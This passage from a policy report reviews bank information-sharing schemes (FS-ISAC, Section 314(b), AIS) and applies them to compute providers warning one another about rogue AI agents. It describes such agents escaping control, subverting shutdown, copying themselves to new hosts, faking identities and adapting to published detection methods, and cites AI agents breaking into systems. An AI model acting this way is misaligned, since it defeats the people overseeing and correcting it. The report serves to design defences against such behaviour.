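Structured Threat Information eXpression (STIX) is a common format for describing threats. It puts each detail in a labelled field, so software can identify an IP address or a file hash and link it to the attack it belongs to. Trusted Automated eXchange of Indicator Information (TAXII) is a protocol for sending STIX records between computers. A bank's security software can use TAXII to collect new records from FS-ISAC and, if the bank allows it, block the addresses in them before anyone reads the alert. The US Department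 of Homeland Security and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, developed both standards and later handed them to OASIS, an international standards body.

FS-ISAC began work on an automated repository in about 2012. According to Banking Exchange's *FS-ISAC automates threat assessments*, FS-ISAC released a pilot version the following year, in which each member connected to a central store. Initial tests collected 6 million indicators from open sources. The next version was supposed to let firms run their own local repositories and link them together.

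In 2014 FS-ISAC turned the project into a joint venture called Soltra with the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which processes most US securities trades. Clancy became its chief executive. Soltra offered a basic version of its software, Soltra Edge, for free, and more than 2,600 organisations in 75 countries had downloaded it by June 2016. But later that year the owners announced they would close the venture, as CyberScoop's *Soltra to be shut down by financial sector partners* reported. People familiar with the business told CyberScoop that Soltra had struggled to make money from a product it had launched for free. The software company NC4 bought Soltra that November (NC4 2016).

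FS-ISAC still offers automated feeds through STIX and TAXII, and through MISP, another sharing system. The feeds contain indicators that members have reported and vulnerability data from an outside supplier. Palo Alto Networks' *Connect to the FS-ISAC IntelX Exchange in Cortex XSOAR* (2024) shows customers how to connect one commercial security product to FS-ISAC. Members in the lower tiers pay extra for a feed, and FS-ISAC shuts down feed accounts that go unused for 90 days.

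Soltra's history is a warning for compute providers about funding. Thousands of organisations wanted the software when it was free, but that demand did not produce a business that could maintain it. The open standards limited the damage because banks could still connect other products to FS-ISAC's feed.

### Exercises, crises and suppliers

Members also meet in groups for particular industries or subjects, such as insurance, payments, cloud security and AI risk. The heads of security at larger firms meet confidentially every month. FS-ISAC runs exercises that range from discussions of an imagined attack to technical drills, and coordinates its members' participation in larger ones, such as NATO's Locked Shields. The wider industry also holds exercises. In July 2013, for example, 500 people from more than 50 organisations took part in Quantum Dawn 2, where they practised responding to an attack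 on a simulated stock market (Clancy, 2013, *Written Testimony of Mr. Mark Clancy*).

By 2014 FS-ISAC had taken over coordinating the sector's response to crises from a separate industry council. It keeps a playbook for recognising and responding to crises, and it can call members together at short notice. It also publishes a cyber threat level for each region, set by a committee of members. Members can nominate themselves for the committee, but FS-ISAC considers how much information they have shared before accepting them.

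In January 2022 FS-ISAC launched a Critical Providers Program for companies that supply essential technology to banks. The program lets these suppliers send information and advice to the whole sector at once during an incident. The founding participant was Akamai, which delivers and protects websites (Akamai, *FS-ISAC Launches Program to Bolster the Financial Sector’s Supply Chain Security*, 2022). In March 2023 Google Cloud became the first major cloud provider to join, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Cloudflare, which carries and protects internet traffic, followed in April 2025 (FS-ISAC, 2025).

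At least one large compute provider, Google Cloud, already works with FS-ISAC, though as a supplier to banks. It agreed to contribute findings from its threat reports and its team of security advisers, which help banks protect themselves. A scheme against rogue agents would instead need Google Cloud to warn its competitors about an account on its servers.

### The attacks on bank websites in 2012 and 2013

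FS-ISAC faced a public test in September 2012, when a group calling itself the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters attacked the websites of large US banks. The group used distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a site with traffic from many computers until real customers cannot get through. US officials blamed Iran, and seven Iranians with links to the country's Revolutionary Guard were later indicted, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Denial of service attacks against U.S. banks in 2012–2013*.

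On September 19, 2012, after outages at Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase, FS-ISAC raised its threat level from "elevated" to "high", citing "credible intelligence" about possible DDoS and other attacks (McRee 2012, *Financial sector advisory*). The alert advised members to stay watchful, install updates and respond quickly to anything malicious (Kitten 2012, *Agencies Warn of New Threats to Institutions, Employees*). This advice was general, and much of it would have applied at any time.

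The banks then began to share more specific information. Institutions that had previously kept quiet about attacks told one another about servers and IP addresses that might indicate the start of the next one, according to SC Media. American Banker reported that security and network staff used FS-ISAC and other channels to do this. Government agencies also took part. Schneck (2014), testifying for the Department of Homeland Security, said the department's role in a DDoS attack included notifying victims.

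Al Pascual, an analyst at the research firm Javelin, credited the banks' cooperation, telling SC Media that they "got hit hard" while they weren't talking but could stop the attacks once they talked. But he also told American Banker that the largest banks had strengthened their own defences, which could explain much of the improvement. The attacks had not ended quickly either. In May 2013, eight months after FS-ISAC's alert, Insurance Journal's *Cyber Attacks On Banks More Serious Than Public Realizes* (2013) reported that the attacks had taken down the websites of more than a dozen banks for hours or days at a time. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said that banks, internet companies and security firms were having trouble keeping up.

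Clancy testified to senators in 2013 that the attackers had blocked or limited some consumer websites for brief periods but had not affected any bank's internal or critical functions. He was then FS-ISAC's vice chairman and was speaking for three industry associations, so he had some reason to play down the damage. Still, Johnson gave a similar account the following year, though he admitted that the attacks had strained the targeted banks' resources.

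The episode shows that competing banks will share technical details when the same attacker threatens them all. It is weaker evidence that the sharing stopped the attacks, since nobody compared banks that used the information with similar banks that did not. Compute providers may also have less reason to cooperate, because a rogue agent that pays its bills may cause its host no trouble, whereas customers could see when a bank's website was down.

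### Customers' names and Section 314(b)

FS-ISAC does not normally pass on the names of suspected customers. Chamberlain, who led a Wells Fargo team on cyber-enabled financial crime, wrote in 2018 that FS-ISAC shared threat information but not personally identifiable information, because of legal and privacy restrictions. She recommended 314(b) when a bank needed to share personal data. Johnson had also told the Senate that the sector's cyber threat data could not be attributed to an individual.

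FS-ISAC's operating rules encourage members to report fraud, attempted account takeovers, stolen card details and research on attackers. The rules also say that members might receive confidential information about another firm's employees, customers or suppliers, and require them to follow a data protection policy. A report could therefore contain personal details, but the system is not set up for one bank to ask another about a particular customer.

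The rules do not mention Section 314(b). FS-ISAC membership does not register a bank with FinCEN. FS-ISAC also could not share under 314(b) as an association, because its members include trade associations, technology suppliers and foreign firms, many of which have no anti-money-laundering duties under US law. Two banks can belong to FS-ISAC and also register for 314(b), but they have to meet each scheme's conditions separately.

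A bank may need both schemes for a single crime. If criminals use malware to steal money and send it to a mule account, the bank can report the malware through FS-ISAC and name the account holder in a 314(b) message. Chamberlain found that banks hesitated to put technical details into 314(b) messages. Banks were used to asking about transactions, and the statute refers to information about suspected people, organisations and countries, so malware not linked to a suspect did not clearly qualify. She argued that banks could still share such details, including malware hashes and cryptocurrency wallet information, when they related to suspected laundering.

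### Advice without orders

Reporting to FS-ISAC is voluntary, and so is acting on what it sends. When it raised the threat level in 2012, it told members what they "should" do but could not require them to do it. But banks do have to answer to their regulators. In April 2014 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which brings together the main US bank regulators, published *Distributed Denial-of-Service (DDoS) Cyber-Attacks, Risk Mitigation, and Additional Resources*, which set out the steps it expected banks to take against DDoS attacks. A bank that ignores an FS-ISAC alert may still have to explain its defences to an examiner, whereas most compute providers have no equivalent supervisor.

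FS-ISAC's antitrust rules also prohibit group boycotts, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone. Neither staff nor members may use an FS-ISAC forum to recommend a coordinated boycott of a supplier. Each member decides for itself how the information it receives affects its purchasing and related decisions. A compute scheme that adopted these rules could circulate a suspected AI agent's wallet address and let each provider decide what to do, but it would have difficulty telling all of them to refuse the agent as a customer.

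## How much the bank schemes are used and what they achieve

Banks can register under Section 314(b) or join FS-ISAC without sharing anything, so membership totals are a poor guide to how much information banks share and an even poorer guide to how much crime the sharing stops. FinCEN publishes figures on registration and some indirect figures on use, but hardly anyone has measured the effect on crime.

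### Registered and eligible institutions

More than 7,200 institutions were registered for 314(b) in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Software vendors often compare the number of participants with the number of filers under the Bank Secrecy Act, which makes the scheme look almost unused. For example, *FinCEN 314(b) Information Sharing* (Berkovic, 2026), an article for the compliance-software company Sphinx, compares about 6,100 participants with more than 324,000 filers, a rate of under 2%.

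Both numbers come from FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025), but they are not comparable. The larger one covers financial institutions "and other e-filers", such as car dealers, which have to report cash payments of more than $10,000 but are not eligible for 314(b). The number of filers also grew from 260,000 in fiscal 2022 (JD Supra, *FinCEN Round Up*) to about 335,000 in 2025. The percentage would therefore have fallen even if no bank had left.

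A better comparison is with Section 314(a), the compulsory scheme in which banks search their records for the government's suspects. In fiscal 2025, 13,887 institutions participated in 314(a), and the number registered for 314(b) was about 52% of that. The Treasury inspector general's audit *FinCEN's 314 Information Sharing Programs Are Useful But Need FinCEN's Attention* (2017) put the figure for 2012 at 18%, based on about 4,000 registrants and more than 22,000 institutions in 314(a). The percentage rose partly because 314(a) shrank, but 314(b) registrations also grew by about 80%.

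Even 52% may be too high, because some eligible firms may not be among those 13,887. Berkovic mentions an unattributed analysis that put participation at about 12% of eligible institutions. The rate was about 2% for money services businesses, such as money transmitters, and over 40% for banks, credit unions and broker-dealers. FinCEN's *314(b) Participation and Reporting* shows a similar pattern for 2020. Of just over 7,000 participants, 4,279 were banks or credit unions, 1,684 were securities or futures firms, and only 486 were money services businesses. The scheme probably reaches about half of mainstream banking and very few of the small firms that move money.

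Registrations fell from 7,790 in fiscal 2023 to about 6,100 in 2024, then recovered most of the loss the next year. FinCEN has not explained the fall. Berkovic suspects that some institutions missed their annual renewal or that their registrations were lost in the move to a new online portal. If so, many banks may have lost their safe harbor because of paperwork.

### How often institutions share

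Banks send 314(b) messages directly to one another or through private platforms, so FinCEN cannot count them and instead counts the suspicious activity reports (SARs) that mention 314(b). The fiscal 2023 figures below come from FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024).

| Period | Registered institutions | Institutions that cited 314(b) in a SAR | SARs that cited 314(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar 2020 | Over 7,000 | 1,523 | 17,384 |
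| Fiscal 2023 | 7,790 | 1,300 | Over 26,400 |
| Fiscal 2024 | Over 6,100 | 1,693 | 48,223 |
| Fiscal 2025 | Over 7,200 | Over 1,690 | Over 65,480 |

Mentions of Section 314(b) in suspicious activity reports (SARs) more than doubled between fiscal 2023 and 2025, from about 0.6% of all SARs to 1.4%. The number of institutions using the scheme hardly changed in fiscal 2025, so that year's growth came from firms already using it. The growth could also reflect a change in how a few of them write their reports, since ten filers produce about 45% of all SARs.

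The count misses some sharing. If a bank clears a customer after questioning another bank, or the bank receiving the information refuses an account without filing a report, no SAR mentions the exchange. Some banks also don't mention 314(b) in reports that relied on it. The count can also overstate sharing, because two banks that each file a report after one conversation add two to the total.

Still, fewer than a quarter of registered institutions mentioned 314(b) in any report in fiscal 2025. Some of the rest are registered but don't take part. The accounting firm Wipfli often audits clients that have never sent or received a request, according to its *Data shows that your FinCEN filing is paying off*. Taylor cites a 2026 Federal Reserve survey of risk officers in which 23% of institutions were not enrolled and fewer than one in five shared information regularly. The survey's 77% enrolment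 rate is well above 52%, so it probably covered a narrower group, perhaps mostly banks.

The 2020 reports also give some idea of what banks share information about. Fraud appeared in 3,222 of them, years before FinCEN tried to settle doubts about whether the safe harbor covered it in a 2026 fact sheet. Only 280 recorded a cyber event, so banks have made little visible use of 314(b) for the kind of technical case a rogue agent would present.

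FinCEN's annual reviews do not give reply times for 314(b) requests or the share that go unanswered. For the compulsory searches under 314(a), investigators told the Treasury's auditors that almost all replies arrived within the two-week limit. In fiscal 2025 these searches covered 6,883 subjects and produced 64,259 positive responses, or about nine per subject. Some of these responses will be for other people with the same name, but the figure suggests that suspects commonly have accounts or transactions at several institutions. A bank that looks for the same information through 314(b) depends on voluntary replies.

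### Why banks stay out

In 2005, a few years into the scheme, industry officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that they were unsure what 314(b) allowed them to share. FinCEN issued guidance in 2009, but Treasury OIG heard similar concerns when it interviewed bank regulators a few years later. Some banks feared that they would fail to meet a condition of the safe harbor or break privacy law. Some small banks wrongly believed that other institutions always had to share.

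One regulator also described the worry that a bank that reveals a customer's financial activity may help a competitor design an offer that wins the customer. The 314(b) rule forbids using shared information this way, but the bank that shared it might never find out. Compute providers would have the same reason to be wary of describing a large customer's usage to another cloud company.

These explanations are second-hand, because the auditors spoke to regulators rather than banks. The auditors also noticed that FinCEN surveyed investigators about 314(a) but did not ask financial institutions whether 314(b) was useful.

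Vendors add some practical reasons. Abrigo, which sells compliance software, lists the extra work of a voluntary task for staff who are already busy, delays to SARs while staff wait for information, and a lack of response from other institutions. Berkovic thinks banks stop asking when their requests go unanswered. He also argues that examiners have been reluctant to criticise a bank for staying out of a voluntary scheme but can criticise a participant for any mistake. A cautious compliance officer could reasonably decide not to register. Vendors have an interest in stressing the burden of manual work, but their complaint about unanswered requests is plausible, since no bank has to reply.

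Registrations rose by 38% between 2012 and 2015, and clearer guidance may have helped a little. FinCEN attributed the rise to its 2013 fact sheet and its director's speeches, but it had no comparison group, so other causes are possible. The latest annual figures end before the June 2026 fact sheet, so they don't reflect any effect it may have had.

### Early Warning Services and FRAMLxchange

Private networks now let banks share information faster than they can by telephone or email. Nasdaq Verafin has run one, FRAMLxchange, since 2015. Investigators at registered institutions use it to exchange intelligence and documents under 314(b) and to build joint cases. About 2,800 organisations use FRAMLxchange, according to *How FinCEN Is Shaking Things Up* (Pacheco, 2026), a newsletter from the business-data company Middesk. If all of them are registered, they make up nearly two-fifths of the institutions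 registered under 314(b).

JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and other large banks own Early Warning Services, which claims 5,000 members, including credit unions, payment companies, merchants and government agencies. Ordinary merchants and government agencies are not eligible for 314(b), so at least some of its work must have another legal basis. Pacheco says the big banks built it for themselves outside the FinCEN programme.

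Early Warning Services says it screened $11 trillion in payments and stopped $3.7 billion in potential fraud. The fraud figure comes closer to measuring effect than anything FinCEN publishes about 314(b), but the company has an interest in reporting a high number. "Potential" fraud may include honest payments that the system blocked by mistake. Member banks might also have caught some of the real fraud with their own software.

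These networks show that banks will pay to share information when it protects their own money. A bank may avoid a loss the same day it stops a fraudulent payment, but a compute provider loses revenue when it stops a rogue agent that pays for its compute, and most of the benefit goes to other people.

### The decline of Automated Indicator Sharing

The US government has its own large scheme for sharing indicators, called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). It began in 2016, after the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 sharing act) required the Department of Homeland Security to build a way for companies to send threat information to federal agencies. CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, runs AIS as a free service that passes machine-readable indicators between agencies, companies and sector bodies in real time.

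The Department of Homeland Security inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) contains the yearly figures. The right-hand column includes defensive measures, such as techniques for blocking an attack.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
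| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Half the participants left in 2021, but the volume of shared indicators fell by only 18%. It collapsed the next year, when one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing. The Record reported that the agency had unspecified security concerns. The recovery in 2024 also depended largely on one participant, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March and soon accounted for 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection.

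The inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping them. An earlier review, DHS OIG (2022), found that the quality of the information barely improved even while membership was growing. The service costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year per participant, based on the number of participants in 2024.

Other audits of the wider federal effort were more favourable. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that policies under the 2015 sharing act had contributed positively to sharing, and noted that companies had no readily available channel before it. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines reviews by several departments' inspectors general, concluded that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024. Agencies also shared information through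 email, websites and meetings. The Treasury did not receive indicators through AIS, but in May 2024 it launched a separate feed for financial institutions. Some of the decline in AIS may therefore reflect a move to other channels. However, the joint report mostly checks whether agencies followed the law, and its favourable conclusion covers the year in which one company supplied most of the indicators.

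### Free-riding

The AIS figures are what an economist would expect if many members were free-riding, or taking a shared benefit without contributing to it. Suppose a provider's analyst spends two hours writing up a suspicious account, and the warning saves half an hour at each of 20 competitors. Two hours of work then saves the group ten. But the provider that wrote the warning already knew about the account, so it gains nothing from sending it. If it will receive the others' warnings whether or not it contributes, it saves the most time by reading them and sending none, but if every member does this, there are no warnings to read.

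More generally, suppose the author of a warning loses *c* by sending it and each of the other *n* − 1 members gains *b*. Sending it benefits the group whenever (*n* − 1)*b* is greater than *c*. Adding members makes each warning more valuable, but it doesn't give anyone a stronger reason to write one, because the author's direct return is still −*c*.

Firms may stay silent for reasons other than free-riding. A small firm may have no security staff and nothing to report, and a bank's lawyers may forbid sharing that its investigators favor. The figures don't show which reasons apply. The remedy depends on the reason, because legal protection helps a firm that is afraid to share but does little for one that has no reason to.

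Section 314(b) partly avoids the problem because many messages are requests, and a bank that asks about a customer wants the answer for its own investigation. The bank that replies has less incentive, which fits the complaints about unanswered requests. A bank gains even less from alerting another bank that has no known link to the suspect. Compute providers would depend heavily on such alerts because they often cannot tell where an agent will go next.

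### Evidence that sharing stops crime

FinCEN's closest thing to an outcome figure for 314(b) covers only eight SARs. They came from the 2021 nominations for its annual awards to investigators who made good use of banks' reports. All eight cited 314(b), and officials found that another institution's information had helped the bank's investigation each time. The cases involved drug trafficking, dark-web activity and investment fraud, among other things. Because they were nominated for a prize, they show that sharing can help a successful prosecution but not how often it does. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN reported that 14 of 37 nominated cases had used 314(a), but gave no equivalent number for 314(b).

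FinCEN can measure results when a programme has a clear goal. Its Rapid Response Program asks foreign authorities to freeze money stolen through online fraud. In fiscal 2025, victims reported $362.6 million to the programme, partners froze $182.2 million, and $95.5 million of that went back to victims. The annual review has no comparable figures for 314(b), such as the number of mule accounts that banks closed after a message or the money they saved. It also doesn't record how many suspicions turned out to be wrong.

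The evidence on indicators is no better. The Homeland Security inspector general asked 135 AIS participants for their views, and ten replied, none of them federal agencies. The private firms the auditors interviewed called the service useful and effective, but firms that answer such questions probably like it more than those that don't. FS-ISAC's best-known figures measure only its size, and the attacks on bank websites in 2012 and 2013 don't allow a clean comparison.

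CISA did once weigh costs against results, and in 2024 it stopped sharing classified indicators after deciding that sharing them cost more in technology and staff than any assumed successes justified. The word "assumed" suggests that even then it had little firm evidence of success.

The banking record has no success rate that a compute provider could use. The schemes may still work, since thefts prevented by sharing are hard to count, and many banks would presumably drop 314(b) if it never helped them.

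### What compute providers could expect

The 314(b) scheme began in 2002 and had about 4,000 participants ten years later. Those firms already had a legal duty to look for suspicious customers. Most compute providers have no such duty, so a voluntary scheme that offered them only a register and a safe harbor would probably attract less use. The big clouds might join quickly because they have security teams and reputations to protect, but small hosts and resellers might behave more like the money services businesses that rarely register. An agent expelled by a large cloud could then look for a small host that never joined.

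Most members of a compute providers' scheme would probably also send few or no warnings. If one or two large clouds supplied nearly all of them, the scheme could work well for years and then lose most of its information when one of those clouds left, as happened to AIS in 2022. Organisers couldn't see this risk from the number of members, so they would need to know how many members send warnings and what share comes from the largest source.

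Unlike Section 314(b), a membership contract could require providers to answer requests by a deadline. The prompt replies under 314(a) suggest that firms can search their records quickly when they must. A deadline might deter some providers from joining, but a smaller group that answers requests may be more useful to investigators than a larger one that does not.

Providers could also avoid the banks' failure to measure results by recording, from the first message, whether the recipient found a matching account, what it did and whether it later reversed the decision. Real cases may be too rare for those records to prove much. No rogue agent has been confirmed to be renting its own compute, so a year without a match could mean that there was nothing to find or that every provider had missed it. Organisers could test whether providers would notice a rogue agent by opening accounts that behave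 like one's, with management's consent but without telling the staff who monitor accounts. They could then measure how long the first provider took to send a warning and how many of the others acted on it.

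## Deciding what suspicion justifies a message and what it contains

A bank that sends a 314(b) message must suspect terrorism or money laundering, and US law defines both. A compute provider has no comparable definition of a rogue agent. Searches in late 2026 found several bills on AI agents that escape control but no enacted definition, though the searches did not cover every state's laws. Providers that want to warn one another would have to write their own definition into their membership contract.

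### The bills before Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Lieu introduced in July, comes closest to a definition. It describes a "loss-of-control scenario", in which an AI system, outside structured testing, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include subverting a shutdown mechanism and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. But the bill covers only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, so it would exclude an agent running on a small open model. An agent built from the Automaton template might also fall outside the bill, because its operator intends it to look after itself.

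The Stop Rogue AI Act, one of two other bills that take different approaches, would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for finding, verifying and controlling agents on an organisation's network. Its sponsor, Representative Gottheimer, compares today's agents to cars without license plates, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*. The second, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would apply hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage, and to developers who fail to take reasonable precautions, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The bill assumes there is an operator or developer to prosecute. It had not become law as of November 9.

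European law doesn't fill the gap. The EU AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the definition fits the most advanced models poorly. The European Commission has stretched the definition to include serious cybersecurity breaches. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), citing Anthropic, note that even the term "AI agent" has no settled definition.

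Running an agent unattended is lawful and increasingly normal. Some agents work in the background for hours without anyone watching, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). A draft bill from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would guarantee agents secure access to certain large online platforms and create a federal registry of trusted agents. A provider therefore can't treat an agent as suspicious just because no one is supervising it.

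The scope of 314(b) is also disputed. American Banker reports that some experts want Congress, not just FinCEN, to settle whether it covers fraud. But banks are arguing about what falls within an existing written list, which compute providers don't have.

### Three possible triggers

Providers could copy the banks most closely by sending a message only when they suspect a crime, such as paying with stolen card details or using an account to break into other computers. Recipients would understand the accusation and could often check it, which would make it hard to smear a competitor's customer. However, security researchers who scan other people's systems might look like intruders.

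This trigger would miss an agent that earns cryptocurrency honestly and pays its bills. It also raises a legal problem, because crimes usually require a particular state of mind. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that panellists at a Congressional Internet Caucus event in October 2026 cautioned that existing law has no straightforward answer when no person intended an agent's harmful act. The membership contract could avoid this problem by listing acts instead of offences, such as "using a payment card without the owner's permission", which doesn't require a guilty mind.

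A breach of the provider's terms is easier to establish. Using that as the standard would cover cryptocurrency mining where the terms prohibit it, false sign-up details, and customers who return after a ban. Kelly and Saade (2025) studied how cloud companies might form a consortium against abuse in *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*. They recommend terms that prohibit malicious cyber activity and let a provider share necessary account information with other providers. They would also ban anonymous payment methods, including cryptocurrency that doesn't pass through a platform with know-your-customer (KYC) duties. That would stop an agent from paying directly from its own cryptocurrency wallet.

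But terms differ between companies, and Conway's marketplace advertises that it lacks checks another provider would require. A breach of terms is also the easiest trigger to abuse. A large cloud provider could forbid customers from building competing products on its machines, then report one that did. A controversial publisher might lose every host because of one company's rule. Senator Hawley, a sponsor of the AI Agent Accountability Act, already accuses AI companies of colluding, and cases like these would give him evidence.

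Evidence that no accountable person controls the account is the most relevant ground for suspicion. A provider could use it to identify an agent that pays on time and attacks nobody. In practice, the provider could check whether anyone it can reach and identify accepts responsibility for what the account is doing. Invented contact details, unanswered calls and payments from a wallet controlled by software on the rented machine would all add to the suspicion. The provider could warn others without first working out whether an unknown criminal was behind the agent.

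Proving that nobody is in charge is hard, however. A customer who doesn't reply may be on holiday or ignoring emails, and an agent might invent a convincing person. Some providers ask new customers to show identity documents on camera, but Kelly and Saade warn that AI-generated documents and live video increasingly deceive even security staff. Resellers make this harder because they typically know who their customers are but can't see what those customers do.

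The test would also miss an agent whose known owner has lost control of it. OpenAI, for example, was responsible for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, though it had not told them to. A provider that finds such an agent should call its owner, and the scheme would need a separate rule for cases where the owner can't or won't stop it.

People who value anonymity would be most at risk from this trigger. A journalist protecting sources or a political dissident may look much like an agent with an invented name. A company could also suggest that nobody is in charge of a competitor's automated service. A federal registry like the one in Warner's draft might help a legitimate agent show that it is legitimate, but providers should not treat absence from the registry as evidence.

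For messages that name a customer, the best choice is probably a combination. The sender would need evidence that no accountable person controls the account, plus at least one act from a short list in the membership contract:

- using someone's payment card or login without permission
- breaking into another computer
- opening an account with a false identity
- returning under new details after a member has closed an account for one of these acts

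An agent has no legal name to give, so if the provider checks identities, the third item could catch even an agent that pays its bills. Many people also give false details online, so doing that should not be enough by itself to justify a message. A breach of one provider's own rules would not qualify unless it was also on the list.

Providers could use FinCEN's standard for suspicion, which requires a reasonable basis but not a firm conclusion. Before sending a message, the provider should try to reach the account holder through contact details that predate the suspicious activity, since an intruder may have supplied any newer ones. If the agent seems to be copying itself elsewhere, the provider could send the message first and say that it has not yet reached the account holder.

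### Two channels for two kinds of information

A provider will often have useful information before it can meet that test. For example, it may have found an agent's software on a hacked server without knowing who put it there. The scheme therefore needs one channel for indicators and another for names.

The indicator channel would work like FS-ISAC. A provider could report a file hash, a server address or a pattern of behaviour to all members without naming a customer, and attach a TLP label, usually GREEN. The threshold for reporting could be low, because recipients would use the information to search their own systems and would not treat it as sufficient reason to close an account.

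Technology companies already share fraud signals in this way. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024, has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and that about 60% of the signals shared were new to the recipient. They propose a similar exchange in which AI developers and cloud companies would look for agents that carry out cyberattacks. Most of their reasoning also applies to rogue agents that rent compute.

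IP addresses and file hashes would get low priority, because a capable agent can change them quickly. Its methods and choice of tools are harder to change. A rogue agent can move to a new address in minutes, but it still has to find money, rent a machine and usually copy a large model file onto it. A description of how it does this may stay useful longer than any address. However, an agent might read a widely circulated description and adapt.

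Attackers can also plant false indicators. In one case that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, attackers fed the web domains of legitimate security companies into researchers' decoy systems, and other security teams then blocked those companies. A competitor could try the same against a small host. Recipients should therefore check an indicator against their own records before acting on it.

The named-customer channel would work like 314(b). A verified member would message one or more other verified members directly, and only when the combined trigger applied. A member of Kelly and Saade's working group complained of seeing some malicious activity on another company's platform but being unable to act on it. This channel would let that provider warn the company that can act.

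Some details, such as a wallet address or login key, could belong in either channel because they aren't names but may identify a single customer. A sensible rule would be to treat a detail as a name if it lets a recipient single out one account, unless the sender has good evidence that only the agent uses it. The address of a server that the agent shares with honest customers would need a warning, since blocking it would affect them too.

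### What banks share and what providers hold

Sidley lists the types of data that FinCEN's 2026 fact sheet allows banks to share. Morrison Foerster adds that FinCEN doesn't limit the kinds of personal information banks can share, as long as the sharing otherwise complies with 314(b). Most items on the list have a rough counterpart at a compute provider.

| What a bank may share | The provider's closest record | Main difference |
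|---|---|---|
| Transactions | Payments, machines rented and hours used | The bill does not show what the machines did |
| Video surveillance footage | A camera check at sign-up, if there was one | Most activity never involves a camera |
| IP addresses and locations | Addresses used to sign up, log in and run servers | An agent may log in from another rented server |
| Device identification numbers | A device "fingerprint" from sign-up or login | The device may be a virtual machine that the agent can replace |
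| Decisions on opening or closing accounts, and the research behind them | Extra checks, suspensions and closures, with the investigator's notes | The reasons depend partly on each provider's terms |
| Monitoring alerts | Abuse alerts and complaints from outsiders | Systems look for different things at different providers |
| A new payee followed by a large transfer | A new login key followed by a large order for GPUs | Honest customers also place sudden large orders |
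| Several accounts with similar details | The same | A company may legitimately have many accounts |
| Logins from distant places | The same | Many developers work through remote servers |

Providers also have some evidence with no close equivalent in banking. They may see a rented machine send a file the size of an AI model to another host, the same software image on accounts that otherwise look unrelated, or commands that arrive day and night at machine speed and change sensibly after each error. This evidence is probably the most useful for recognising an agent, and no bank regulator has had to decide how widely it may be shared.

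They can also expose much more about a customer. A payment record describes the bank's own service, while the files on a rented server are the customer's property and may include other people's data. A message should normally rely on what the provider can see from outside the machine. If an investigator has a lawful reason to look inside, a hash of the agent's software is safer to share than a copy of the disk.

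### A sample message

Suppose Mr Doyle runs a small shop and has rented a server from Provider A since 2021. He hasn't used the account for five months when it starts renting GPUs. Provider A suspends it and sends this message to Provider B.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference and handling | A-0147, with Provider A's digital signature. RED: for Provider B's abuse team only |
| Subject | The account of Mr P. Doyle. Original email address, new login key and wallet address attached |
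| Observed facts | On March 4 at 01:10 UTC, someone logged in from a device new to the account and changed its email address. The account then started 12 GPU servers. Commands arrived every few seconds for 31 hours. A wallet new to the account paid $1,200. At 07:40 on March 5, one server sent 60 gigabytes to an address at Provider B (attached). Mr Doyle answered the phone number he gave in 2021 and said he had done none of this. |
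| Inference | An intruder controls the account. The intruder is probably an AI agent that has copied itself to Provider B. A person may be directing it. |
| Confidence | High that Mr Doyle is not in control. Medium that an AI agent is. Low that no person is directing it. |
| Account holder | Probable victim of an account takeover. Do not refuse him service because of this message. |
| Source of evidence | Provider A's login, billing and network records, and its call with Mr Doyle. Nothing from other members. |
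| Action taken | Provider A suspended the servers at 08:10 on March 5 and kept the logs. |
| Expiry date | March 12 for the IP address and June 5 for everything else, unless Provider A renews the message |
| Permitted uses | To find and investigate related accounts, to decide whether to open, restrict or close them, and to protect Mr Doyle's own accounts. Not for sales or pricing. |
| Contact | Provider A's abuse desk, on the number in the members' directory. Send corrections there. |

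The message meets the combined trigger because someone used Mr Doyle's login without permission and nobody accountable has accepted responsibility for the servers. Provider A doesn't need to be sure that the intruder is an agent.

Provider B can check most of the facts. It can look for the 60-gigabyte transfer in its own logs and see which account received it. It might find that the account belongs to a university laboratory, where a researcher can explain the activity. If Provider A had written only "rogue agent detected", Provider B would have had to accept or reject that conclusion without any facts to check.

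Public reports about AI agents often fail to make this separation. Mittelsteadt and colleagues criticise Anthropic's report on a hacking campaign because it attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group without giving the evidence. The report also claimed that AI had carried out 80–90% of the operation without explaining how Anthropic measured that share, so readers can't tell how far to trust either claim.

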